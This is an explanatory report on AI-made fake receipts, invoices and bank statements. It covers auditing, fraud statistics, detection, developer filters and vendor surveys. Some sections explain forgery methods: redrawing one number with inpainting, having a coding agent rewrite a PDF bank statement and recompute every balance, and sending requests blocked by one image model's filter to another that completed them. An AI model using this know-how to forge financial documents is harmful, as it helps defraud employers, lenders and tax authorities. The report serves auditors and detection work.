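# AI-made fake receipts, invoices and bank statements in expense fraud and auditing

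## What receipts, invoices and bank statements are used to prove

A source document, such as a receipt, an invoice or a bank statement, is a record made at the time of a transaction and later used to support an entry in the accounts. The people who rely on accounts almost never saw the transactions, so they infer them from these documents, which are now usually photographs or PDFs. A receipt supports the claim that a customer paid a shop a certain sum on a certain day. An invoice records a supplier's demand for payment. A bank statement lists what went into and out of an account over a period, and the closing balance.

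Outside company accounts, lenders ask for bank statements to check an applicant's income, and tax authorities accept receipts as support for deductions. An article from the University of Technology Sydney gives the example of a marketing consultant with a marginal tax rate of 30% who invents A$4,000 of business expenses. If nobody notices, the false receipts save the consultant about A$1,200 in tax.

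Since March 2025, when OpenAI released an image model that could put readable text into a photorealistic picture, making fake receipts, invoices and bank statements has required almost no skill. In this report, an AI-made fake is a false document that someone produces or alters with a generative model, even if the model changes only one field. The damage a fake does depends on who looks at it, when, and what they can compare it with.

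### From purchase to payment

A consultant on a business trip pays $64 for dinner with her own card. The restaurant gives her a printed receipt with its name and address, the date, the dishes, the tax and the total. She photographs it in an expense app. Software reads the merchant, date and amount from the picture and fills in a claim, and she adds the reason for the meal. The software then checks the claim against company policy, such as the limit for dinner, and against earlier claims, in case she has already submitted the receipt. Her manager sees the claim as a line on a screen and approves it, perhaps without opening the picture. Someone in finance may review a selection of claims before the company pays them.

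At each of these points, the reader takes the receipt as proof that the dinner was bought, that it cost $64 and that the consultant paid. The receipt doesn't show whether she ate with a client or with her sister, so reviewers need context to check that. In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute, Esther Phillips of the law firm Tenet Law recommends comparing receipts with employees' diaries and past claims. If the consultant had used a company card, the card issuer would have sent her employer the merchant, date and amount directly. Because she used her own card, the photograph is the company's only record of the purchase.

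Companies normally check a supplier's invoice more closely. Suppose a factory orders 200 valves at $45 each. The purchasing department issues a purchase order for $9,000. When the crate arrives, a warehouse worker counts the valves and enters a delivery record. The supplier sends its invoice, and a clerk or a program in the accounts department compares all three documents, a check that accountants call a three-way match. If the order and invoice show 200 valves and the delivery record shows 180, the factory holds the payment until somebody explains the gap. If all three agree, the factory accepts that it owes $9,000, and the payment later appears on its bank statement.

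The match is strong because the company's own staff wrote two of the three documents, ideally in different departments. An invented invoice for valves that nobody ordered fails, however good it looks. But much spending escapes the full check. Consulting advice involves no delivery of goods to count, and many companies pay small or urgent invoices without a purchase order. The match also covers goods, quantities and prices, but not necessarily the bank account to be paid. Someone who knows about a real order can copy the real invoice, change the account number and pass the check.

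### What an external auditor does with the documents

Months later, an outside accounting firm arrives to give an opinion on the annual accounts. One of its basic procedures is vouching, in which the auditor picks an entry in the accounts, then asks for and inspects the document that supports it. For the valves, the auditor would start from a $9,000 purchase in the ledger and work back to the invoice, and probably to the order and delivery record.

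Vouching starts from recorded entries, so it can find an invented purchase but not one that nobody recorded. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, separates occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (the accounts include every transaction they should). Vouching tests only occurrence. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, describes a reviewer who has vouched 40 invoices, tying each to its order, delivery record and bill, while another invoice sits unrecorded in somebody's inbox.

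To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, from source documents to the ledger. ACCA, an accountants' professional body that reviews its members' audits, found auditors drawing sales samples from the ledger when they should have traced sales orders or till rolls into the accounts. To find unrecorded purchases, the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests checking payments made after year-end for any that belonged to the year before. Forged documents mainly threaten tests of occurrence, because a person hiding a debt usually needs to remove a document rather than fake one.

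A large company records far more purchases than auditors could check against supporting documents, so they use audit sampling, which means testing some items in a population to draw a conclusion about all of them. In a PCAOB example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. Because the sample is one-twentieth of the population, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole.

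Audit samples are often small relative to the sums they cover. For its *Thematic Review* (2023), the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, entered one scenario into the sample-size calculators of seven large audit firms. The scenario was a balance of £31.5 million at the firms' highest risk level, with no evidence from other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. If the average invoice in that balance were £5,000, there would be 6,300 invoices, and the auditor would examine little more than 1% of them. Most firms allow a smaller sample when other procedures have already supplied some evidence.

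How many items the auditor needs depends heavily on materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader of the accounts. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since replaced, used the US Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have changed a reasonable investor's view of the available information. In practice auditors turn this into a number. The international standard, in a version that appears in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer, which would be $500,000 on a profit of $10 million. Auditors then work to a lower threshold to leave room for errors they do not find. In the British reports examined for the FRC's *Snapshot 2 Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, this threshold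 was most often 75% or more of the full figure.

An audit can miss a bad item because the sample left it out, or because the auditor examined it and did not recognise the problem. The PCAOB calls the second possibility nonsampling risk, and notes in its standard that such a failure would defeat the procedure even if the auditor examined every item. A convincing forgery creates this risk, and a larger sample does not remove it.

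### Three frauds that use false documents

An employee who pads expenses repeatedly deceives an employer over fairly small sums. Fraud examiners classify this into four methods: describing a private purchase as a business one, overstating a real expense, inventing an expense, and claiming the same expense twice. Only overstating and inventing expenses require a false document. An employee who claims a private dinner as a business expense, for example, can submit the genuine receipt.

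An outsider who sends a false invoice may invent a supplier or imitate a real one, and has to get past the accounts department only once, perhaps for a large amount. The company's protection depends on comparing the invoice with its own order and with bank details it already holds.

Management that falsifies the accounts records sales that never happened or cash that does not exist to make the company look better. The documents are meant to convince the auditor and, through the auditor, lenders and investors. The checks that stop other false invoices give little protection here, since the managers direct the people who write the orders and delivery records. Managers may also give the auditor the bank statement themselves, which played a part in several large audit failures.

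The best-known figures on fraud by insiders come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Type of scheme | Share of all cases | Median loss | Median duration | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
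| Expense reimbursement | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months | $1,900 |
| Billing | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Financial statement fraud | 6% | $1,000,000 | 24 months | $41,700 |

"Billing" means that an insider gets the employer to pay a false or inflated invoice, typically from a shell company that the insider owns, or an invoice for personal purchases. The table excludes false invoices from strangers because the survey counts only people who defraud the organisation they work for. In organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 28% of cases involved billing and 19% involved expenses, compared with 18% and 10% in larger ones.

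ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and only if the investigation was over and the culprit reasonably certain, so these figures don't measure how common fraud is. The medians are probably well above the typical padded expense claim, because the survey leaves out small fraud such as adding $15 to a taxi fare twice a month. Billing has changed little since the previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), which put it at 22% of cases with a median loss of $100,000. Across all schemes, the median loss fell from $145,000 to $104,000 between the two editions. Many of the newer cases began before image models could draw a usable receipt, so neither comparison is a good test of AI's effect.

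Audits are not designed to find the typical expense or billing scheme, though people commonly think they are, because the amounts can be far below the materiality threshold. For the manufacturer with a threshold of $500,000, the median expense scheme is about 7% of that threshold and the median billing scheme is 18%. An auditor may find either by chance, but the company's own software, managers and finance staff are responsible for catching them. The median financial statement fraud, in contrast, is twice the threshold.

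### Forgery before generative AI

People forged these documents long before 2025. In the ACFE cases, 39% of schemes involved newly created false paper documents and 33% involved altered ones. Newly created and altered electronic documents each appeared in 28% of schemes. Only 11% of schemes involved no concealment.

Forgers usually used one of two methods. The first was to open a scan of a real receipt in a photo editor and change, say, $24 to $84. To do this well, the forger had to find or copy an 8 in the same typeface, match the blur and paper grain, and correct the subtotal and tax so the figures still added up. The quicker method was a template fake, made with a website or program that filled in a fixed layout. The user picked a style, such as a petrol station or hotel, entered a name, a date and some items, and downloaded the receipt within minutes. But the layouts were generic, so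 a reviewer who knew what that hotel's bills looked like, or who saw the same odd spacing on receipts from two different restaurants, had reason to suspect a fake.

Documents were worth inspecting partly because they were hard to fake. Customers get a receipt free when they pay, but anyone faking one had to put time and skill into it or risk detection. A convincing receipt was therefore easier to get for people who had really bought something, so a reader could infer the purchase from it. In the "fraud triangle", a standard model, fraud needs an incentive, a rationalisation and an opportunity. UTS similarly argues that technical barriers used to restrict the opportunity even for people who had the other two.

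The effort and expense of forgery must have deterred small frauds far more than large ones. Half an hour of careful retouching is worthwhile for a $90,000 invoice but not for a $15 taxi ride, and managers inventing a million dollars of revenue could always afford a good forger.

Inspection uncovered few of the ACFE cases. Tips were the initial means of detection in 43% of them, document examination in 5%, and external audit in 2%. These figures leave out frauds that people abandoned or never tried because someone in finance was going to look at the receipt. Nobody has counted those, but preventing them may have been most of inspection's value.

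### How to measure whether a check works

Two numbers describe how well a manager or a program spots fake documents. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of fake documents that the checker flags as fake. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine documents that it flags as fake. Both are needed, since a program that flagged every receipt would have a detection rate of 100%.

Because fakes are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged receipts are genuine. If 100 of 10,000 receipts are fake, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will catch 90 fakes, miss 10, and flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine receipts. Staff who follow up all 585 flags will question nearly 500 honest claims and find a fake less than one time in six.

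Most detectors give each document a score and flag those above a cut-off chosen by the user. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because the AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that produce more false alarms than any finance department would tolerate.

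## How image and language models make false documents

The errors that a manager or a program might find in a fake depend on how the forger made it. A forger can have a model generate a whole receipt, redraw one number in a photograph of a genuine receipt, or rewrite the text inside a PDF.

### Generating a whole receipt

The forger describes a purchase, such as a restaurant dinner on a certain date and for a certain sum. A language model writes the contents of the receipt: the restaurant's name and address, the dishes, the prices, the tax and the total. An image model then draws that text on a slip of paper, adding creases and shadows so it looks like a photo of a receipt on a table. In ChatGPT, both steps happen in one conversation.

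In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a collection of fake receipts for testing detectors, generating the text and the images separately. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the text for 159 categories of merchant, giving each receipt eight to ten items, a subtotal, tax at 8.25% and a total. They then passed each text to GPT-Image-1, the version of OpenAI's image model for outside developers, and got 935 pictures. Ren works at Scam.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI fakes.

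Most of these receipts do not add up. The researchers used other AI models to check the sums. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 flagged a mismatch between the items and the subtotal on 97.2% of the fakes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged one on 85.9%. Both flagged wrong tax on about three-quarters. The gap between the two models suggests that one or both misread some pictures, and nobody checked every receipt by hand, but even the lower figure is far more than a working till would produce. Some errors are small enough that few people would notice them on a dinner claim. In one example from the paper, the items come to $24.74 and the subtotal reads $24.99.

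Unlike a till, an image model produces a receipt's total without doing any addition. It has learned from many pictures what receipts look like, including what sort of figure usually appears next to the word "subtotal", and it draws digits that fit there. Even when the language model has supplied the right figure, the image model has to reproduce it as a shape, and a 7 can come out as a 9. Zhang and colleagues blame this drawing step for the errors, but some may have started earlier, because GPT-4o also wrote its sums by predicting likely characters, without a calculator.

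Earlier image models rarely produced correctly spelled words, and correct sums were rarer still. The words on generated receipts became readable well before the numbers became consistent. OpenAI's DALL·E was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps to form a picture. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive, according to a safety document OpenAI published for the launch (OpenAI, 2025). It builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. It is also part of the same model that handles text in ChatGPT.

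Generated receipts also contain factual and visual errors. The best-known early example was a $277.02 bill from Epic Steakhouse, a real restaurant in San Francisco, which a user posted on X on 29 March 2025. It had more than 2.3 million views five days later, when The Daily Dot published *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025). One reader recognised it as fake because nothing at Epic costs less than $10, and another noticed that the letters did not bend with the creased paper. In the GPT4o-Receipt collection, some shops have addresses in "Anytown, USA", and some otherwise sharp receipts suddenly turn blurry at the top.

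### Redrawing one number in a photograph

In inpainting, an image model redraws one marked region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. The forger supplies a photograph of a genuine receipt, marks the total, and gives a new amount. The model fills the marked region with new digits, imitating the typeface, the ink and the paper around them. The logo, address, creases and lighting come from the original photograph, so the model has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

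The difference between generating a receipt and editing a photograph of one was visible within days of GPT-4o's launch. Black Dot Research's *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025), a fact-check from Singapore, compared a receipt that ChatGPT had generated from scratch with a photograph of a real restaurant receipt after a French user had asked ChatGPT to change its text. The text on the generated receipt seemed to float above the paper, while the edited photograph looked far more realistic.

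Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used inpainting on a much larger scale in *AIForge-Doc*, another paper with a Scam.ai co-author. They changed one number in each of 4,061 photographs and scans of real receipts and forms. The altered region typically covered 0.9% of the picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made nine-tenths of the edits, and a service called Ideogram v2 Edit made the rest.

The researchers estimated that each edit cost about $0.01 and took under a second, with Ideogram charging twice as much as Gemini. At those prices, the whole collection would have cost about $45. The per-edit estimate covers one request to the model, so a forger who checks the result and tries again will need more time and slightly more money. Even at a few seconds and a few cents per receipt, forgers could profit from altering receipts that were too small to be worth retouching by hand.

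Wu and colleagues tried seven image models and rejected five. They tested four of the five on the same four documents with 20 differently worded instructions, and none of the 320 attempts produced an acceptable result. One model drew convincing digits with the wrong values, such as 112,800 or 155,700 in place of 196,718. Another often painted the words of the instruction onto the receipt. The fifth, FLUX Fill Dev, needed more graphics memory than the researchers had, so they never used it at scale.

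Wu and colleagues conclude that accurate edits require a model that understands language as well as images. Their evidence is weaker than it appears from the 320 attempts. One of the four failures was nominally GPT-Image-1, but the service fell back to DALL-E 2, a 2022 model, and returned small, blurry pictures, so that result is little evidence about OpenAI's newer models. The researchers also judged success themselves, by comparing each altered document with its original by eye, although GPT-4o did no better than chance when they asked it to pick out the altered documents.

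When inpainting is used to change only the total on a receipt, the items and tax still match the old total, however well the model draws the new one. Retouching in a photo editor has the same problem. A long supermarket receipt would need many matching edits, but a parking ticket or taxi slip that shows only a total needs just one, because it has no other amounts to conflict with the new total.

The one-cent figure is evidence that changing a few digits convincingly is cheap, but not that a whole altered receipt will be consistent. Prices and totals were the main target only in the collection's 1,000 Indonesian receipts. In the other documents, the researchers often changed a telephone number, a street number or the number of days in a returns policy.

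### Changing the text inside a PDF

Many bank statements and invoices never exist on paper. The issuer sends a native PDF, which contains text and fonts instead of a picture of a page. For an amount such as "$3,200.00", the PDF stores the characters, their font and their position on the page, whereas a photograph stores only pixels.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs, runs them and corrects their errors. Given a genuine bank statement in PDF form and a description of the desired change, it can write a program that replaces the characters in the file. The new PDF keeps the issuer's logo, layout and fonts, and a reader can still select and search its text. Because no image model drew the page, it has no floating letters or misshapen digits. People could already alter PDFs with ordinary editing software, but the agent does the skilled and tedious parts.

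Much of the tedious work in altering a bank statement is arithmetic. Suppose a loan applicant wants a monthly salary payment of $3,200 to read $5,200. The total of money received and every later balance, including the closing balance, must also rise by $2,000. If the statement covers three months, the applicant has to change three payments, and the balances rise by $4,000 after the second and $6,000 after the third. An image model would probably get some of these figures wrong, but a coding agent calculates them with a few lines of code, so adding up the columns no longer reveals the forgery.

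The remaining errors come from the way PDFs store text. To save space, a file often includes only the font characters used on the original page, so a new digit may appear in a slightly different typeface. The file may also place each piece of text separately, so a longer number can stick out of its column. If the bank signed the file digitally, any later change breaks the signature. The agent can also miss a figure in an unexpected place, such as a yearly summary on the last page. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this method, so their error rates and prices do not apply to it.

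### How the models changed from March 2025 to November 2026

The dates for OpenAI's models come from the company's own announcements, and those for Google's from Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025).

| Date | Model | What changed for documents |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | Readable text in realistic pictures, in up to a minute each |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, or "Nano Banana" (Google) | Edits to single numbers for about a cent |
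| 20 November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Cleaner text, and edits without starting the picture again |
| 21 April 2026 | GPT-Image-2, sold as ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | Dense text, and a mode that reasons and searches the web before drawing |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | Edits that disturb less of the surrounding picture |
| 4 November 2026 | Images 2.6 (OpenAI) | Low-quality pictures in as little as six seconds |

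Legible text was the first obstacle that image models overcame, though it took longer than the launch publicity implied. OpenAI advertised accurate text in March 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025), yet Fortune still described clean text as a new ability when Nano Banana Pro appeared eight months later. In *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* (2026), also from Scam.ai, Zewde, Ren and colleagues collected 10,217 images from X that users or the platform had labelled as AI-made in the model's first six days. Software could read text in 82% of them. People tend to post their better results, so this is not a success rate, but it shows that text in generated images was routine by spring 2026.

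The most important change for receipts is the "thinking" mode of April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes how this mode lets the system reason, use tools and search the web while it prepares an image. Such a system can add up the prices before it draws them. It can also look up a restaurant's menu and address, the kind of detail that exposed the Epic Steakhouse bill. The image model can then copy digits instead of inventing them, though it can still copy them incorrectly.

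The error rates in the GPT4o-Receipt collection therefore describe fakes made with OpenAI's first model of this kind. A check that relies on arithmetic errors will catch fewer fakes made in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues wrote that this clue would lose value as image models improved.

Later releases improved image editing. When a user asks a chatbot to change one detail of a photograph, other details may also move or blur. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the new model is better at changing only what the user asked for, including over several rounds of edits. OpenAI meant this for advertising and product pictures, but someone altering a receipt also needs the rest of the image to stay the same.

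OpenAI also offers its image models inside Codex, its coding agent. One system can now calculate consistent figures in code and then generate an image that shows them. This largely removes the separation between calculating and drawing that caused errors in the 2025 receipts.

### Identity documents

Some documents, such as passports, driving licences and similar cards, are much harder to copy than a receipt. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested a range of image models on them, including Nano Banana Pro, Flux-2 and Qwen-Edit. The models had to generate documents from scratch, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add text. The paper dates from January, three months before GPT-Image-2.

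The models reproduced the layout and colours well enough to convince a casual viewer, but they got the fine details wrong. They smoothed away the thin interlaced lines in the background and garbled the microtext, which is print so small that it looks like a line to the naked eye. Portraits looked like grey digital photographs instead of laser engravings. Even when Vinogradov marked one area for editing, the models sometimes damaged the text and patterns around it.

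The texture of an identity card is hard to copy because it comes from physical manufacturing. Issuers combine several printing methods, special inks and materials such as polycarbonate, and each leaves its own texture. An image model learns mainly from ordinary photographs of cards, where much of that texture is invisible. Vinogradov concludes that unmodified models pose a limited threat to checks that examine material and texture. He also thinks that OnlyFake and VerifTools, two well-known underground sellers of fake identity documents, rely mostly on templates and conventional editing, and that AI plays a minor role.

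His study reports only his own expert observations and does not count how often each model failed. He also makes a large exception for blurred, compressed or badly lit photographs, which many companies accept from customers. The details that separate a genuine card from a generated one disappear in such photographs.

Newer models probably weaken part of his finding, because OpenAI says it has reduced garbled small text and damage outside the edited area since April 2026. Better image generation helps forgers less when customers must tilt the card in a short video, because a hologram changes with the angle and a still picture shows only one view.

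The security features that the models failed to reproduce in Vinogradov's tests are absent from most of the documents that support a company's accounts, including receipts and bank statements. A receipt is plain text on cheap paper, printed by any of thousands of tills, with no microtext or hologram for a model to get wrong, and a native PDF has no physical original.

### What developers forbid, and what their tools refuse

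OpenAI's usage policies ban fraud, but the company did not stop its 2025 image model from drawing receipts. An Axios reporter tested the tool on the day it reached free users (*Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool*, 2025). It made a receipt for two coffees from Philz Coffee, a real chain. The first version was unconvincing, but further requests produced a better one. It also made a document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, with the salary included. It refused to copy a New Jersey driver's licence and offered an unconvincing generic identity card instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed fake bank transfers, degrees and medical prescriptions made with the same model.

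OpenAI defended this through a spokesperson, who told Axios that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible", and that it monitored images and acted when users broke its rules. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* reported that the company also pointed to the metadata that marks each picture as AI-made, and that another spokesperson, Taya Christianson, suggested that fake receipts could help in "teaching people about financial literacy".

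Fake receipts have honest uses, such as film props or training for staff who check expenses, although the financial literacy argument drew some mockery. The fraud happens when somebody submits the picture to an employer, which the developer does not see. A filter can refuse all driving licences, since few people have a good reason to make a realistic copy of one. Refusing every receipt would block many harmless requests, and a filter that relied on the stated purpose would miss forgers who leave it out. Coding agents raise the same difficulty, because businesses have ordinary reasons to correct figures in their own PDF invoices.

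Developers have since added more filters. For Images 2.0, OpenAI describes checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. In one test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the model made 685 such pictures, and the filters caught all but 27. OpenAI gives violence and sexual content as examples of what it tested, but does not list forged documents as a category.

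In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the category where fraud would most naturally belong, "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", had the highest share of unsafe images reaching the user, at 2.86% and 3.27% for the two new models, compared with 1.09% and 1.41% overall. OpenAI does not say whether a fake receipt would count as unsafe in that test, so even a perfect score would not show that the filters block fake receipts.

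People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). That is too many for humans to review closely, so the company must rely on automatic checks to find forgeries.

One company's refusal also does little if another accepts the request. While Wu and colleagues were building their collection, Ideogram's filter flagged 83 of their requests, about a sixth of those assigned to it. Most were for government forms or for receipts with real Malaysian business addresses and registration numbers. The researchers sent the flagged requests to Gemini, which completed all of them. Other image models, including several that Vinogradov tested, are free to download and run on a private computer, where no developer can screen the requests.

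## How common AI-made receipts are in expense claims

Most figures on AI-made receipts come from companies that sell expense or invoice software. AppZen counts the fakes its software catches, Ramp adds up suspicious supplier invoices, and Emburse, Perk and Medius commission surveys. None of these figures measures the share of all expense claims supported by an AI-made receipt, though some news reports treat them as if they did.

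### What AppZen's software caught

AppZen's software checks expense claims for large companies. The AI-made share of the fake receipts it flagged rose from 0% in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). AppZen had earlier told the Financial Times that the share was about 14% in September 2025, and other outlets repeated that figure, including Fox Business in *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. Nearly all the other fakes came from templates. Template fakes made up 29% of the total in May 2026, down from 95% to 100% a year earlier, according to Thrift's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (2026), an article on an accounting-software company's blog.

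Over 12 months, AppZen found 1,471 AI-made receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies had submitted to claim $148,143. That is about two receipts and $200 per employee, and about $850 per company. Almost a quarter of the total came from one of the ten largest companies in the US, where 142 employees in 22 countries submitted 340 receipts worth $34,953, more than at AppZen's 25 European customers combined.

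The 70.8% is AI's share of the fake receipts that AppZen caught. Müller (2025), in *AI fraud*, wrote instead that AI-made fakes were 14% of all the receipts AppZen reviewed. The PYMNTS headline applied the 71% to all "expense fraud", which also includes claiming a private dinner with a genuine receipt. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, calls fakes of every kind "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees". If 10 receipts in 10,000 were fake and AI had made seven of them, AI's share would be 70% of the fakes but 0.07% of all receipts.

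### Why the share rose so fast

Detection improved over the same months, but that cannot explain the whole increase, because image models could rarely draw a readable receipt before March 2025. AppZen's chief executive, Anant Kale, told the New York Times that the company started building a detector for chatbot receipts after he saw posts about ChatGPT's new image tool. The Star also published the interview, as *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025).

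AppZen's 0% figure therefore comes from a month when there were few AI-made receipts to find and the company had not yet built a tool to find them. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts*, a promotional article, describes the company's new detection methods as "still evolving and improving". As those methods improved, AppZen would have flagged more AI-made receipts even if employees had submitted the same number every month.

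The count could also be too low because it leaves out fakes that the detector misses, and image models have become better at drawing receipts since 2025. But some flagged receipts may be genuine, and the reported figures don't include a false alarm rate.

AI's share also rises when people switch from templates to AI. Suppose AppZen flagged 100 template fakes in one month of 2025, then 29 template fakes and 71 AI-made ones in a month of 2026. AI's share would have risen from 0% to 71% while the total number of fakes stayed the same. Many people could have switched. AppZen says that users created more than 3.5 million fake receipts on the four most popular template sites in six months. Many of those receipts probably never reached an employer, since people also make them as jokes or drafts, but faking receipts still seems to have been common without AI.

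*Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), the Accounting Today article that PYMNTS drew on, reports that AI has overtaken templates as the main way to fake a receipt. AppZen's data support this for the fakes it catches, but they do not show whether employees now submit more fakes than before.

### The size of a typical claim

The AI-made receipts in AppZen's data averaged $101, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. Thrift gives a median of $32 for the AI-made receipts. A few large claims pull up the average. One telecoms employee in Australia claimed $12,900 with 11 receipts, nearly 9% of the total claimed by all 745 people.

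That employee also helps explain why Australia ranks second among countries in AppZen's data by value of fakes but is not in the top five by number. India leads by number and the United States by value. The rankings partly reflect where AppZen's customers have staff, so they are poor evidence of where employees cheat most.

Verma believes that forgers deliberately keep their claims below the limit for automatic approval at many companies. He says AI has replaced one large fake with "a pile of tiny ones nobody bothers to review". Insightful Accountant's *Medius' Census* reports that in a 2026 survey of 2,386 finance executives for the invoice-software company Medius, 87% admitted having ignored a small suspect claim.

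The low median fits Verma's explanation but is weak evidence that anyone chose the amounts to stay under a limit. Many business meals and taxi rides are cheap, so someone who invents an ordinary lunch will usually land below the limit without trying. Easier forgery would also lower the average by itself, because it makes small claims worth faking. Two receipts per employee is also a small number, although the same people may have submitted others that AppZen missed.

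Some employees submit fake documents repeatedly. One person at a European optical retailer submitted 45 fakes across 15 expense reports, at an average of just under $50. Treasury News Network reports that 41% of the offenders at one Fortune 10 company were repeat offenders. AppZen found fake bills from AT&T and Xfinity, which sell phone and internet service. An employee can claim a bill like that every month, and a manager who has approved one has little reason to check later ones.

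### Ramp's $1 million of supplier invoices

In October 2025 the finance-software company Ramp launched AI agents that process supplier invoices. Ramp said the agents had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices for early users in 90 days (Bramwell, 2025, *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*). Fox Business and ICAEW both quoted this figure alongside AppZen's 14% in articles about fake expense receipts.

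A footnote to Ramp's *AP just became autonomous* defines the figure as the total value of bills that the agent flagged as fraudulent and that users then deleted. These were supplier bills, not employee receipts, and Ramp does not say that AI made any of them. Its agents also check payment history and changes to supplier details, which can expose a false invoice whether or not the forger used AI.

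The figure is imprecise even as a measure of invoice fraud. A user might delete a flagged bill because it was a duplicate or contained a mistake. Ramp does not say how many bills were involved, so a few large ones could account for most of the million dollars.

### What employees admit to

Emburse, which sells expense software and company cards, hired Atomik Research to survey 1,000 professionals in the US and 1,000 in the UK on 5–8 May 2026. According to Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026), 34% of respondents (40% in the US and 29% in the UK) said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense.

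Emburse also says that 36% used AI tools their employer paid for. This must be 36% of the people who admitted making a fake, since 36% of all respondents would be more people than had made one. So about 12% of all respondents had faked a receipt with an employer's AI tools.

Emburse describes the same answers in different ways. Its American press release, *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), divides the 40% into 19% who had invented a purchase, 15% who had raised the price of a real one, and 6% who had replaced a lost receipt. In its longer article, Emburse says the 19% used AI to claim more than they had spent on the original purchase, which sounds like inflating a real expense.

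The British release, Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate*, changes the meaning further by describing the 29% as having used AI "to generate or manipulate expense receipts to top up their salary". This wording includes employees who altered genuine receipts, but excludes those who only replaced a lost receipt for a real expense, such as a taxi ride. None of the three texts quotes the survey question, so readers cannot tell which description is right.

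In the American release, 9% of the professionals surveyed said they had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts, which casts doubt on the survey as a whole. That figure is hard to believe, unless people counted a saved prompt as a tool. Some people click through online surveys without reading the questions, and even a few of them can greatly inflate the figure for something rare. Emburse's margin of error of three percentage points covers random variation in who was sampled, not careless answers or ambiguous questions.

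Perk, which sells travel and expense software, got similar headline numbers from a different group. For its *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026), the polling company Censuswide surveyed 8,000 people in five countries in April 2026. All worked for companies with at least 250 employees and travelled for work at least twice a year.

| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Share |
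|---|---|---|---|
| Emburse | US professionals | Generating a fake receipt with AI | 40% |
| Emburse | UK professionals | Generating a fake receipt with AI, or "generating or manipulating" receipts | 29% |
| Perk | Business travellers in five countries | Submitting an AI-generated receipt at least once | 40% |
| Perk | Business travellers in five countries | Doing so regularly | 8% |
| Perk | UK business travellers | Doing so regularly | 5% |

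In Perk's survey, the share falls from 40% for "at least once" to 8% for "regularly". Emburse's 29% for Britain includes people who did it once, while Perk's 5% counts only those who do it regularly, so the two can't be compared directly as rates of AI receipt fraud. Perk also asked about submitting a fake receipt, whereas Emburse's main figure covers generating one, which someone might do out of curiosity without ever claiming it.

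The surveys are hard to reconcile with what AppZen caught. Suppose 10,000 people file expenses at the Fortune 10 company where AppZen found 142 offenders. If 8% of them regularly submitted AI-made receipts, there would be 800 regular offenders, and if 40% had done it at least once, 4,000. Either the software misses most offenders, the people who answer such surveys differ from this company's staff, or the surveys overstate the problem, and the survey data can't show which explanation is right.

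### What finance staff report

For Medius' *GPT 5.0 Launch Sparks Fresh Concern for Finance Teams*, Censuswide surveyed 1,000 finance professionals in the US and UK in July 2025, and 30% reported a rise in faked receipts since the beginning of 2024. Medius linked this to OpenAI's models, but the period began more than a year before ChatGPT could generate convincing receipts. Respondents also gave their impressions of faked receipts of all kinds, so the survey doesn't show how many were made with AI.

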